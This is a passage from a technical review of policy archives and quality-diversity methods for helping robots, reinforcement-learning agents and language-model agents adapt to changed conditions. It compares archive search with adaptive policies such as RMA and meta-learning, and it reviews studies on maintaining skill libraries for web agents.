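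The original method precomputes the expected scores by running every policy in every condition. ENA starts with these scores as rough guesses and corrects them as it goes, so it can drop a policy that fails in the condition where it was expected to work. After each episode, it also mixes a small amount of a uniform distribution back into its belief, because the conditions may change again.

### What the ablations isolate

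Vicco Zarate and Vicco trained ENA on CartPole under three combinations of gravity and pole, named after Mars, Jupiter and Earth. They then froze its networks and tested it on these three conditions and two new ones. An episode counted as a success if the pole stayed up for at least 475 steps. An ablation removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The table gives the success rate over 30 runs.

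| Searches harder after failure | Archive | Change detection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 38.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 24.7% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 48.3% |
| Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 58.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 83.2% |

An archive without change detection did not help, and in one comparison it did harm. With detection, the full system reached 83.2%. The experiment does not show how much of this result came from sorting policies by physics, because detection also changed two other things. It let the archive hold five policies per group instead of five in all, so the full system ended with about 16 policies, and it reset the agent's running statistics after each change.

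The measured gain combines the effect of extra search with the effect of more practice. Every version trained for the same number of episodes, but the full system used 4.9 million environment steps, while the version without the extra search used 0.34 million.

A cleaner ablation used the same training and archive throughout and changed only the rule for choosing a stored policy at test time. Bayesian policy reuse succeeded in 83.2% of episodes, compared with 59.2% for running the highest-rated policy for the detected physics and 53.8% for running the highest-rated policy overall. With either of these simpler rules, the agent did no better than it did without an archive. How an agent chooses a policy can therefore matter as much as having an archive, although this test does not show whether the advantage of Bayesian policy reuse came from weighing the physics evidence or from learning from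 the scores.

### Against ordinary learning algorithms

In a separate comparison, Vicco Zarate and Vicco gave every method the same number of environment steps. On CartPole, ENA succeeded in 83.9% of test episodes, a version of SAC in 74.5% and PPO in 73.8%. Nearly all of the difference came from the Jupiter condition, where ENA still averaged 461 steps. SAC was slightly better than ENA on Mars and Earth. PPO learned every condition faster than ENA, and typically first solved Jupiter after about 48,000 steps, compared with 106,000 for ENA.

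The test favours an archive, because ENA could switch between policies while PPO and SAC had to use their final network without further training. If PPO could relearn Jupiter as quickly as it first learned it, it would need about 48,000 steps each time Jupiter returned. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often conditions change and how serious a failure would be in the meantime.

On the half-cheetah, ENA kept all of its performance on the two earlier conditions, while SAC kept 34% on average and PPO 39%. But even after forgetting half of what it had learned on the first condition, SAC scored 4,353 there, more than twice ENA's 2,000. Of the five test conditions, ENA beat SAC only on rough ground under heavy gravity, by 2,417 to 1,301. ENA used much smaller networks than SAC because random mutation works poorly on large ones, so we can infer little from the comparison about how an archive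 of policies trained with SAC would do.

### When old conditions simply return

Other systems keep only one policy for each condition they detect. *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) presents MBCD, which learns models of how the world responds to actions and limits how often its detector gives false alarms. When a known condition returns, MBCD reuses the policy for that condition. *Statistical Context Detection for Deep Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Dick, Nath and colleagues, 2024) presents SWOKS, which measures how much recent experience differs from earlier experience and uses a statistical test to decide whether the task has changed or an old one has returned. SWOKS can respond to changes in reward as well as in physics, whereas ENA's detector ignores reward.

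If a condition returns exactly as it was, behavioural diversity should add little. The policy that did best there before will do best again, provided that the agent had learned the task, ranked its policies correctly and recognises the condition. TeLAPA's results on revisited tasks fit this reasoning. On the two tasks that a single stored policy had mastered, that policy succeeded in 100% and 97% of cases, and TeLAPA in 100% and 99%. TeLAPA's advantage came from the other three tasks, including one where it succeeded 36% of the time and the single stored policy never did.

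Lillo and Cheney argue that TeLAPA's higher overall score shows the value of keeping several policies per task. But the agent they compared it with, which stored one policy per task, also learned every new task from scratch, whereas TeLAPA could start from any earlier task's policies. Testing an agent that stored one policy per task and probed all of them whenever a new task arrived would show how much the other 255 or so policies per task contribute, but they did not do this.

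ENA's results suggest a different use for spare policies. Keeping several per condition protected ENA against unreliable ratings, and the policies did not need to behave differently to do so. ENA's archive has no behaviour descriptor, and it rejects a newcomer as a duplicate only if its weights are nearly identical to those of a better policy. In 37 of 90 test phases under familiar physics, Bayesian policy reuse mostly ran a policy other than the highest-rated one for that condition. It succeeded in 90% of the episodes in those phases, compared with 64% for the rule that always ran the highest-rated policy. The ratings were unreliable because ENA had rated its policies at different times against different standards.

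Diversity ought to matter most in new conditions, because an agent with one policy per known condition has no policy made for them. ENA was tested in two new conditions. One had gravity close to Earth's, and the policies learned under Earth's gravity worked almost perfectly. The other had twice Jupiter's gravity, and ENA usually failed to match it to a known condition. It averaged 382 steps there, about the same as PPO (380) and SAC (394). TeLAPA's results are more encouraging. It learned 50% of tasks on first exposure, compared with 41% for the best competing method, but the confidence intervals overlap.

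## Do stored strategies help agents built on language models?

TeLAPA and ENA store separate neural networks. An agent built on a large language model usually relies on one network that its users cannot easily retrain, so it stores text that steers that network. The text may be a prompt template for approaching a task, a written plan from an earlier success, or a code skill, a short program the agent can call instead of working out every step again. The text and the model together act as a policy because they determine what the agent does next.

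Skills stored as code go back to Voyager (2023), an agent that wrote its own library of programs while playing Minecraft. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) counts Voyager's library among the early ones and describes how the idea spread to agents that use websites and write software.

### Can entries that share a model fail separately?

If every entry depends on the same model, they may all fail together, as the simulated walker's five policies did under the strongest push. A new prompt can easily make an agent search nearby rooms before distant ones, but it is less likely to help if the model misinterprets the scene or what a tool does.

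Research on programs written by language models suggests that changing the prompt has little effect on which failures occur. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scores how often two programs fail on the same inputs. A score of 0 means the overlap expected from independent failures, and positive scores mean more. The scores for different prompting styles all lay between 1.98 and 2.08, but the choice of model had a strong effect.

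Even using a different model or agent only partly helps. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 34 of 52 pairs of programs by the same coding agent failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 87 of 158 pairs by different agents, counting only pairs for which the correlation is defined. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also share errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *ProbeAgent* (2026), four of nine pairs of related agent set-ups shared a specific kind of failure, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs.

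None of these studies tested an archive of planning prompts. They suggest that such an archive would help mainly when an agent fails because of how it approaches the task, and much less when it fails because of the model's knowledge or perception.

### An archive of planning prompts

In *Discovering Diverse Planning Policies for Multimodal Embodied Agents with Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used MAP-Elites to build an archive of prompt templates. Their agent searches a simulated house for food or other household objects and carries them to a delivery area. It has 2,000 steps and can carry two objects at a time, or three with a container. Such agents often fail through a series of reasonable-looking actions that lead nowhere, such as searching the same corridors again, rather than through a single disastrous mistake.

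Each template has a fixed part, which describes the task and the available actions, and four sets of rules that the search can edit. The rules cover how to gather information, how to judge progress, when to commit to an action, and what to do after repeated failures. The search works as follows:

1. Pick a base template from the archive or from a separate working population, and two more from the population.
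2. Find rules that the second template has and the third lacks, reword them, and insert them into the base template. Each inserted rule has a fixed chance of staying.
3. Sometimes revise the result further, using notes on what helped or hindered earlier runs.
4. Run the new template and score its quality, a weighted average of success and efficiency.
5. Compute its descriptor and enter it in a 10 by 10 grid under the usual MAP-Elites rule.

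The descriptor has two numbers:

interaction intensity = information-gathering actions / all actions

goal-directedness = advancing actions / (advancing + backtracking + repeated low-value actions)

Suppose a run has 200 actions, 70 of which gather information. By the second measure, 33 actions advance the task, 12 backtrack and 15 repeat something of little use, for a total of 60. The run's descriptor is then the pair 70/200 = 0.35 and 33/60 = 0.55.

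During a task, the agent follows one template at a time. Whenever it reaches a new milestone, the program saves a checkpoint with the state of the house, the agent's history and its progress. If the progress record does not change for ten steps, the program treats the agent as stalled. It then restores the checkpoint and switches to the untried template furthest from the current one in descriptor space. The program clears the list of tried templates when the agent reaches the next milestone or has tried them all.

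For example, if the template at (0.35, 0.55) stalls, the agent would skip the nearby one at (0.45, 0.65) and choose one at (0.85, 0.15), because a similar template would probably stall in the same way.

This rule is much cruder than the damaged hexapod's search. It does not use the quality scores, and a failure does not lower the agent's expectations of similar templates. It also measures distance only from the template that has just stalled. If a cautious template fails and the agent switches to a hasty one that also fails, the next choice may be another cautious template almost identical to the first.

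### How much comes from switching?

Xu and colleagues compared the full method with two reduced versions. One never switched templates, and the other switched after a stall but did not use the descriptors to choose the next template. The table also includes a planner with hand-written rules and CoELA, an agent with separate modules for perception, planning and control. Every method except the rule-based planner used GPT-4. Scores run from 0 to 1.

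| Method | Food | Other objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Switching with simplified selection | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| No switching | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| CoELA | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Rule-based planner | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The full method scored 0.16 higher than the version without switching. Switching itself accounts for 0.10 of that gain, and choosing by behaviour accounts for the other 0.06. In tasks with food, each contributed 0.07. In tasks with other objects, switching contributed 0.14 and choosing by behaviour only 0.04.

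Both parts of this estimate are uncertain. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues describe the simplified selection as choosing by quality alone or at random, two rules that might perform quite differently. The comparison also doesn't include an agent that goes back to the checkpoint and retries with the same template, so the benefit of switching templates can't be separated from any benefit of going back.

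The archive did not help without switching, as a single template scored 0.31, well below CoELA's 0.39. Switching with simplified selection scored only 0.02 more than CoELA, so most of the full method's lead depends on choosing by behaviour, even though this added less to the score than switching did. The full method still beat CoELA with each of two other language models, by 0.09 and 0.07, and used about 10% fewer tokens with GPT-4. It also beat three well-known prompting methods, but these scored between 0.15 and 0.27, below even the rule-based planner.

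In a pilot test, Xu and colleagues applied the idea to an agent that follows written directions through scanned buildings. A conventional trained network handled routine navigation. When the network stalled, a policy from a separate archive briefly took over. Success rose from 35.2% to 37.3% over 1,839 episodes in 11 buildings, or about 39 more successes. If the two results came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −1 to +5 points. Both methods were tested on the same episodes, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but Xu and colleagues do not report one. The pilot is weak evidence that the method works beyond household transport, and it provides little evidence about language models because the main navigator was not one.

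In these tests, the agent got stuck because its approach did not suit the situation, not because conditions such as the layout of the house or the controls had changed. The detector might also respond to a real change, since it does not have to identify the cause of a stall, but it depends on the benchmark's milestones to measure progress. Outside a simulator, an agent can seldom return to a checkpoint. The main model, GPT-4, dates from 2023, and newer models may get stuck less often or change their approach without a new template, which would make the archive less useful.

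### Code skills on changed websites

Studies of web agents come closer to a real shift in conditions, because websites change their layout and controls. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presented ASI, an agent that turns successful runs into Python functions, such as one that searches for a product. The agent repeats the task with the new function and keeps the function only if a language model judges the task a success, the run used the function, and every call changed the page. ASI completed 40.4% of 812 tasks on simulated websites, compared with 32.7% for the same model without skills and 36.3% for an agent that stored its experience as text.

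Wang and colleagues then moved the skills to real websites. On the retailer Target's website, the search function still worked, but the product-sorting function did not, because it relied on a drop-down menu and Target has a sidebar. The agents often noticed such mismatches and rarely called the outdated functions. With its old skills, ASI succeeded in 90% of shopping tasks, compared with 80% without skills, and the gains on a forum and a map site were larger. Letting the agent update its skills made its runs slightly shorter but did not raise its success rate. The researchers tested only ten tasks per site and left out purchases and other actions that an agent cannot undo.

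When the sorting function in ASI's library fails, the agent has to click through the page itself, so its backup is the model's general ability. The library is not designed to hold several ways of doing the same job.

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested four such methods more systematically, with 355 tasks on copies of three web systems: GitLab, Magento and WordPress. The agents learned skills on one version of a site, then attempted the same tasks on another version or with another visual theme. In some tests, pop-up windows also blocked the page. The table shows success rates averaged over three language models.

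| Method | Original site | Original site with pop-ups | Changed site | Changed site with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI (Python functions) | 53.7% | 24.4% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| AWM (written workflows) | 50.1% | 22.5% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| WALT (tools built from site functions) | 46.8% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 19.1% |
| SkillWeaver (functions learned by exploring) | 35.1% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 9.7% |

Broken skills can explain only part of this decline. ASI called a skill 0.18 times per task on the original site and 0.10 times on the changed one, so most tasks involved no stored skill. AWM has no code to break, yet it declined almost as much. Pop-ups obstruct any agent, and the comparison did not include an agent without skills, so it is unclear how much harder the tasks became. A more direct measure is the share of ASI's skill calls that failed, which rose from 10% on the original site to 14% on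 the changed site and 36% when the changed site also had pop-ups.

Training, like a skill library, can leave an agent dependent on a familiar website. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) rebuilt three websites in six versions each and found that text-based agents became brittle after training on a single version.

The way a skill identifies parts of a page affects how well it works after a change. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) presents skills that find an element by its role, such as "the search input", instead of by an identifier in the page's code. When the researchers shuffled those identifiers, added delays or repeated the tasks a week later, success fell by at most 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 for two rival methods. These changes were mild, and none removed or redesigned a control.

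Agents can also make better use of skills they already have. Chen and colleagues froze ASI's library and added a step in which the model proposes two actions, checks whether each looks feasible on the current page, and compares them. The actions can be stored skills or ordinary clicks. Average success rose from 37.9% to 41.3%. The gain was 6.6 percentage points when pop-ups blocked the original site, but only 0.5 points on the changed site without pop-ups, so the method did little to help agents handle the new layout.

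In a separate test on Magento, the full method succeeded in 39.2% of tasks, compared with 32.7% when the agent took the model's first proposal and 8.1% when it picked one of the checked proposals at random. Alternatives therefore made the agent worse unless it had a good way to choose between them.

### Finding and repairing outdated skills

An outdated skill often gives no sign of a problem. After a software update, the agent can still load and follow the skill's instructions, even if they name a command that no longer exists. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, examined 49 skills for software work and confirmed that 22 relied on something that had since changed.

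Their monitor, SkillGuard, checks for such problems without running the skill. It lists the packages, web addresses and settings mentioned in the skill's text and identifies which ones the skill needs. For example, a version number matters in an installation command but not in a comment. SkillGuard then checks only the necessary items against package registries and other public sources. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, whereas checks that didn't separate out the necessary items had a false alarm rate of 40%.

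Such checks take much less work than the re-evaluation that a damaged robot needs, because a skill's text lists many of its dependencies. But they miss dependencies that nobody wrote down or that show up only when the skill runs. When the researchers supplied a list of known changes, SkillGuard found 76% of the resulting problems with the best of five language models and 24% with the worst. Without a list, it flagged 12 of the 22 outdated skills. It also flagged two skills that the researchers had labelled as up to date but later judged to be outdated.

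A model repaired outdated skills far more often when it was told which assumption had failed (78% of cases) than when it was told only that the skill was outdated (10%). The success rate was 60% with a plain description of the change and 80% with three rounds of self-correction, neither significantly different from 78%. Fan and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which does not prove that the skill works. Repair is harder when a change requires a new procedure, and it failed in all three cases where a service had changed how users log in.

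Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested repair on a larger scale in *Repo2Skill-Evo*. They first showed that the skills were worth maintaining. On tasks from ten software projects, GPT-5.4 scored 8.7 out of 10 with skills and 5.9 without. Access to the full source code gave about the same score as the skills but used five times as many tokens.

They then gave six agents the skills for an old version of a project and the official list of code changes in the next version. The agents had to revise the outdated lines and leave the rest alone. The study covered 105 releases from 57 projects, with a median of 92 outdated lines per release. The score was

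F₁ = 2 · (outdated lines changed) / (outdated lines + all lines changed)

If 92 lines are outdated and an agent changes 100 lines, 70 of them outdated, it scores (2 × 70)/(92 + 100), or 73%. An agent scores badly if it rewrites everything or changes too little.

The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 69.7%, and the worst, using MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 29.9%. The agent using GPT-5.4 changed 75% of the outdated lines, but only 56% of its edits were to outdated lines. The MiniMax-M2.5 agent's edits were mostly correct, but it changed just 23% of the outdated lines. Telling the agents which files were affected raised their average score on the 20 hardest releases from 33% to 45%, so they had trouble both finding the right files and deciding what to change in them.

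Duan and colleagues chose releases that they knew had made skills outdated, so the results show how hard repair is but not how often it is needed. They did not test whether the repaired skills helped agents do their work.

Other systems maintain the library as a whole. *SkillOps* (2026) uses fixed rules to repair, merge or retire entries before an agent uses them, with almost no calls to a language model. Removing bad skills can also depend on a reliable judge. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, describes an analysis of Ratchet, a system in which a judge scores skills the agent has written. If the judge passes at least (1 − τ)/2 of failed runs, where τ is the margin for removal, a skill that never works can stay in the library. With τ at 0.2, that threshold is 40%. Lucky scores keep poor gaits in a robot's archive in a similar way.

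The same review covers robots that store skills as code. It found no study that made controlled changes to the robot, its camera, its controls or the physics and reported how much of the skill library still worked without adaptation.

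## Is an archive better than one policy trained to adapt?

Suppose a four-legged robot is walking when one of its knees locks half-bent. If it has an archive, it tries stored gaits until one works. Its designers could instead have trained a single policy to keep it walking with a locked knee, or to adjust within a second. Cully and colleagues did not include such a policy in their hexapod comparisons.

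### Training over randomised conditions

Domain randomisation trains one policy in a simulator whose settings change from episode to episode. The policy maximises its average reward,

E[R(π, e)]

where R(π, e) is the total reward that policy π earns under conditions e, and the average runs over the range of conditions that the designer chose. To prepare for a locked knee, the designer would lock a random joint at a random angle in some of the episodes. When a real knee locks, the robot runs no trials and its policy does not change.

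The drawback is that the robot may have to use one gait in every condition. Suppose a fast gait scores 1.0 with healthy joints and 0 with a locked knee, while a cautious gait scores 0.7 in both cases. If the knee locks in 20% of training episodes, the fast gait averages 0.8, so training favours it and the robot fails when its knee locks. If the knee locks in 40% of episodes, the fast gait averages only 0.6, so training favours the cautious gait and a healthy robot performs 30% worse than it could. In that second case, a policy that could detect the locked knee would use both gaits and average 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88.

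### Inferring the conditions from recent movement

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, a different team from the one behind SMERL, built a policy that can tell. Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA, has two stages of training, both in simulation:

1. Train a base policy that receives the true conditions. Seventeen numbers describe the robot's load, the strength of each of its 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers, z, and the policy chooses its next movement from z, the robot's current state and its last action.
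2. Train an adaptation module to estimate z from the last half second of states and actions, because a real robot cannot look up the true conditions. During this stage the simulated robot walks with the module's own estimates, which are poor at first, so the module also learns from stumbles.

On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate ten times a second. Half a second of walking gives the module 50 steps, each with 30 measurements and 12 commands, for a total of 2,100 numbers. The damaged hexapod's search gets one speed measurement from an eight-second trial. This difference in the amount of data explains much of why RMA adapts faster.

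If a knee locked, the record would show commands that produced no movement, and the estimate of z would probably change. The robot might still be unable to walk, because the base policy never learned what to do with a locked joint. In training, no joint ever locked, and motor strength varied only between 90% and 110% of normal. Kumar, Fu and colleagues did not test a locked joint, but they found that RMA could handle some conditions beyond its training. The real robot carried 12 kilograms, its own weight, after training with at most six, and it crossed a foam mattress although it had never trained on ground that gives way.

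They also compared several methods in simulation, over conditions slightly wider than those in training:

| Method | Episodes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true conditions | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical quantities themselves instead of z | 56.5% |
| RMA without its adaptation module | 52.1% |
| Finding z from runs in the new conditions | 41.7% |

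The method in the last row is the closest to searching an archive. It looks for a good z by running the policy in the new conditions, which took 40,000 steps. The test was hard for any method that learns by trial and error, because the conditions had a 1% chance of changing again at each step, or about one change per second. A robot that needs eight seconds per trial could never keep up. An injury such as a locked knee doesn't keep changing like this, so the result does not show that inference beats trial and error after an injury.

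### Learning to learn from a few steps

Meta-learning trains a network so that a small amount of new data improves it a great deal. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a model that predicts the robot's next state s′ from its state s and action a. At every step, the robot adjusts the model's weights θ using its last M steps:

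θ′ = θ + ψ · ∇ (1/M) Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

The gradient ∇ points towards weights that would have predicted those steps better, and ψ sets the size of the adjustment. Training optimises θ so that one such adjustment gives good predictions of the next few steps. A planner uses the adjusted model to choose an action, and the weights return to θ before the next step.

When the knee locks, the model at first predicts that the knee will bend. After a few wrong predictions it stops predicting this, and the planner searches for movements that work without the knee, so nobody has to store a limping gait in advance.

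In one simulated test, the researchers made one of the half-cheetah's joints go limp rather than lock. Other joints had failed in training, but this one had always worked. Their method did better than a model trained without meta-learning, even when that model was updated with gradient steps at test time. Training a model to adapt therefore matters, as well as being able to update it.

Their test on a real robot comes closer to an unforeseen injury. They trained a small six-legged robot with its body intact, for about 30 minutes each on carpet, styrofoam and turf, and then removed a leg. The robot adapted while moving and followed its path, while the two versions without meta-learning drifted. But this robot has only two motors, each driving the three legs on one side, so it only had to find two better speeds, whereas the hexapod with an archive had to find a new way to coordinate its legs.

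A network with memory can adapt within an episode without changing its weights. Nagabandi and colleagues built a version with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. It did well where a longer history helped, but their version with gradient updates was better overall. Kumar, Fu and colleagues tried feeding the history of states and actions directly into the walking policy, but this produced unnatural gaits and poor performance, so RMA keeps the two networks separate.

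### Training after the fault

The remaining option is to keep training after the knee locks. *Provably Efficient Model-based Policy Adaptation* (2020) presents a method that needed 10,000 to 50,000 steps in the changed environment. At RMA's 100 steps a second, that would be roughly two to eight minutes of movement, much of it with a poor gait. Ordinary training with PPO took far longer but reached higher rewards on two tasks.

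Earlier training also affects how well a policy adapts, and one that performs well before adapting may not improve much afterwards. In simulated tests described in *Meta Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-real Domain Adaptation* (2019), a policy trained with domain randomisation performed better at first, but a meta-learned policy overtook it after a few updates. In two cases the randomised policy got worse as it adapted.

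The table shows what each method would mean for the robot with the locked knee. The figures for what each method requires come from different robots and faults.

| Method | Needed before deployment | What it uses after the fault | Cost of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive with guided search | Thousands of varied gaits, usually from an intact simulated robot | One score per trial | About 8 trials and 66 seconds on the hexapod |
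| Domain randomisation | Training episodes with locked joints | Current sensor readings | No trials, but perhaps a cautious gait at all times |
| RMA | The same episodes, plus an adaptation module | The last half second of movement | Less than a second |
| Meta-learned model | 1.5 to 3 hours of varied experience in the simulated tests | The last few steps | Less than a second |
| Network with memory | Varied experience | What it remembers of the episode | No separate trials |
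| Further training | Any reasonable policy | Many runs under the new conditions | 10,000 steps or more |

Counting falls would be fairer than counting trials, but none of these studies reports falls after a joint locks. Fast adaptation does not prevent every fall. Even RMA failed in about a quarter of its simulated episodes, and a robot can fall in the half second the module needs to fill its record.

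### Walking policies trained for faults

Since RMA, researchers have included broken joints in training. According to *FT-WBC* (2026), early learned controllers for quadrupeds recovered from a small set of sudden failures. Later ones were trained on many combinations of faulty joint, failure type and severity, and the most recent also try to handle failures outside the training set. *FT-WBC* extends this work to legged robots with an arm, where a faulty leg affects the arm's reach as well as how the robot stands.

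The methods vary. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) lists policies that take the fault as an input, controllers with several levels, and student policies that learn from teachers with different compensating gaits. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) cites work on a controller for impaired joints trained with random joint masking.

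A locked knee is a foreseen fault for these controllers. A quadruped with 12 motors has 12 joints that can lock and 66 pairs of joints, and a simulator can vary the angle at which each one locks. Modern training can easily cover these cases, so a locked joint is no longer a good example of a fault that only an archive could prepare a robot for.

### The nearest direct comparisons

Tests that compare an archive with a policy trained to adapt, using the same robot and the same damage, are hard to find. Allard and colleagues compared their hierarchy only with other archive methods. Kim compared one search over stored gaits with another, with random choice, and with doing nothing. Two other studies include a single learned policy, but neither policy was trained to handle change.

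Grillotti and colleagues gave their diverse repertoire and the single gait from DayDreamer the same learning system and the same amount of training, which makes the comparison fairer. On the real quadruped, the repertoire with its search beat the single gait under every kind of damage except failure of the back right leg. In one run with a failed leg, the search needed eight trials. However, the repertoire also scored higher than DayDreamer on the undamaged robot, so some of its lead after damage may come from better walking in general. With two runs per condition, that effect is hard to separate from the benefit of adapting to damage.

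Xu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, trained ten varied policies for each of four simulated robots, then broke a joint or weakened a motor. They also trained one ordinary PPO policy and ten ordinary policies that differed only in their random starting points. The single policy did significantly worse than any set of ten, but it had only a tenth of the total training because every policy received two million steps. After the damage, the researchers also tested each of the ten policies for 20 episodes, 200 in all, and kept the best. Comparing the varied policies with the ten ordinary ones is fairer, and the gain from variety was smaller and less consistent. With a broken ankle, the four-legged robot scored 1,365 with varied policies and 1,119 with ordinary ones. The one-legged hopper with a broken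 foot scored about 1,000 whatever the method.

In the continual-learning tests with changing friction, fine-tuning a single network did better than TeLAPA's archive on two of three robots.

### What a fair test would need

Xu, Ma and colleagues' single policy had too little training, but the imbalance can also go the other way. RMA trained for 1.28 billion steps, or about 148 days of simulated walking, in 27 hours on a desktop computer. The hexapod's archive took 6.3 years of simulated walking and two weeks of computing. A fair comparison would give a single policy as much simulated experience as that archive, roughly 16 times what RMA had, which is enough to cover a great many faults.

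**Equal knowledge of the possible changes** is a condition that is easier to break without noticing. Kim prepared for recovery by running gaits under amputations, fractures and joint locks on three of the hexapod's legs, then tested the same three kinds of damage on the other three legs. The method also received a description of the damage. The rival search had data only on how well each gait worked on an intact robot. With locked joints, Kim's method ended with a gait that scored 0.164 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, and some of that difference surely comes from the earlier runs with locked joints. Descriptors can give the same kind of help. Xu, Ma and colleagues made their policies differ in how they moved their legs, which is a good choice when the expected damage is to a leg.

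A fair comparison gives an archive and its rivals equal time after conditions change. An archive search should not get 200 uncounted episodes while its rival gets none. *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (2024) gives its archive a similar advantage by testing every stored skill on a humanoid with a failing knee motor and reporting the best. A better rule would count all time from the moment the knee locks, including falls, failed trials and pauses for planning. Rivals that can learn should be free to use the same amount of time for learning.

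A fair comparison needs changes outside every method's training range. If a policy trained with locked knees, locking a knee tests how well its training anticipated the damage, whereas for an archive built on an intact robot it tests recovery from damage that wasn't anticipated. Both are worth measuring, but they need separate results. Nagabandi and colleagues came closer to the needed test when they removed a leg from a robot that had trained only on different floors.

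The test should also include both lasting changes and frequent ones. An archive search could not keep up with RMA's simulated test, where conditions change every second. If an injury lasts for the rest of the mission, the robot has time to benefit from the search.

### The case for each

There is a stronger case for an adaptive policy than for an archive when designers can list the likely changes. Adaptive policies respond before the robot has walked far, use all the sensor data, and can follow conditions that drift, such as a shifting load or a floor that gets wetter. An archive search that has settled on a gait has to start again when conditions change. Kumar, Fu and colleagues also object to any method that needs minutes of walking in a new situation, because a robot that has not yet adapted may fall and break while it gathers the data. The hexapod's search took about a minute, so this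 objection applies to it less strongly.

The case for an archive is that it can help a robot recover from changes its designers did not anticipate. Allard and colleagues argue that designers cannot predict every situation a robot will meet. Xu, Ma and colleagues add that choosing the range for domain randomisation takes expert knowledge and repeated attempts, and that the resulting policy may be too cautious. Searching an archive requires only a performance score that remains valid after the change. The search can also switch the robot to a quite different gait, whereas a policy that infers conditions can only give responses it learned in training.

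That argument is limited because an archive has a training range too. The search finds its gaits on an intact body, and its descriptor determines which differences the search preserves. Mailer and colleagues' archive lacked the gaits needed when two adjacent legs failed, just as RMA's base policy had not been trained with locked joints. On present evidence, a policy trained on joint faults looks like the better first defence against a locked knee, with an archive as a reasonable backup if that policy fails. No experiment described here has tested that ranking directly.

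### Combining the two

A robot can combine an archive with policies trained to adapt. *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation* (2020) describes a small example. The researchers trained three policies on variations in the robot's geometry, and these policies can adapt to a new environment. A search selects one of them using 30 runs in that environment, divided unequally among the three. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also trained three policies for each rival method and reported the best. However, their own three policies differ only in their random starting points, so the method provides several attempts but isn't designed to make them diverse.

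The student policies that learn from teachers with different compensating gaits combine the two ideas in another way. The designers collect varied solutions during training, then teach them all to one student network. After a fault, the robot does not need to search an archive, but it depends on the student to recognise which gait to use.

RMA is also more similar to Grillotti and colleagues' repertoire than their results suggest, because both use one network to produce different ways of walking from a short list of numbers, z. RMA infers z from recent movement, while the repertoire's search finds it by trial and error. A robot could start with the inferred z and search only if it still walks badly, though neither team tested this.

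The entries in an archive could also be adaptive policies themselves. Each gait would have its own adaptation module to handle changes such as a heavier load or a slippery floor. The robot would switch gaits only for a problem the module could not fix, such as the locked knee. The archive would then need fewer entries, because it would not need a separate version of each gait for every kind of floor.

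Such an archive would be harder to organise by behaviour. An adaptive policy changes its behaviour with the conditions, so a descriptor recorded on a healthy robot may be inaccurate after a fault, and two entries that used to differ could end up with the same limp. Trials would have to last long enough for each policy to settle. Training time would also limit the size of the archive. At RMA's 27 hours per policy, ten entries would take a desktop computer 11 days, and 13,000 would take 40 years. Sharing one network among the entries would reduce the training time, but the entries might then fail together.

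## How close are the tests to open-world change?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose nearly every change before testing the agent. Outside the laboratory, agents face open-world changes, which their designers did not foresee. Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, imagines an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters a new region. Unfamiliar kelp may foul its propellers, strong currents may drag it off course, and chemical reactions near a volcanic vent may degrade its batteries. The main argument for archives is that they help with such changes, so it matters how closely the tests resemble them.

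### What the experiments changed

| Perturbation | Who chose it? | Does it persist? | Can the agent still measure its fitness? | Can the agent start again after a trial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or unpowered legs, hexapod | Cully and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with an onboard camera that is occasionally wrong | The method assumes so, though later methods do without |
| Stuck joints, robot arm | Cully and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as the distance to the bin | Yes, because the arm stays in one place |
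| Friction, hexapod with leg damage | Kaushik and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from its observed movement | No |
| Gravity, simulated robots | Chalumeau and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from the simulator | Yes |
| Wind, simulated lander | Gallotta and colleagues | For ten rounds | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| Revisited grid tasks | Lillo and Cheney, in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* | Until the next task | Yes, from a reward for success | Yes |
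| Stalls, household agent | Nobody | Until the agent makes progress | Partly, from the benchmark's milestones | Yes, from a checkpoint |

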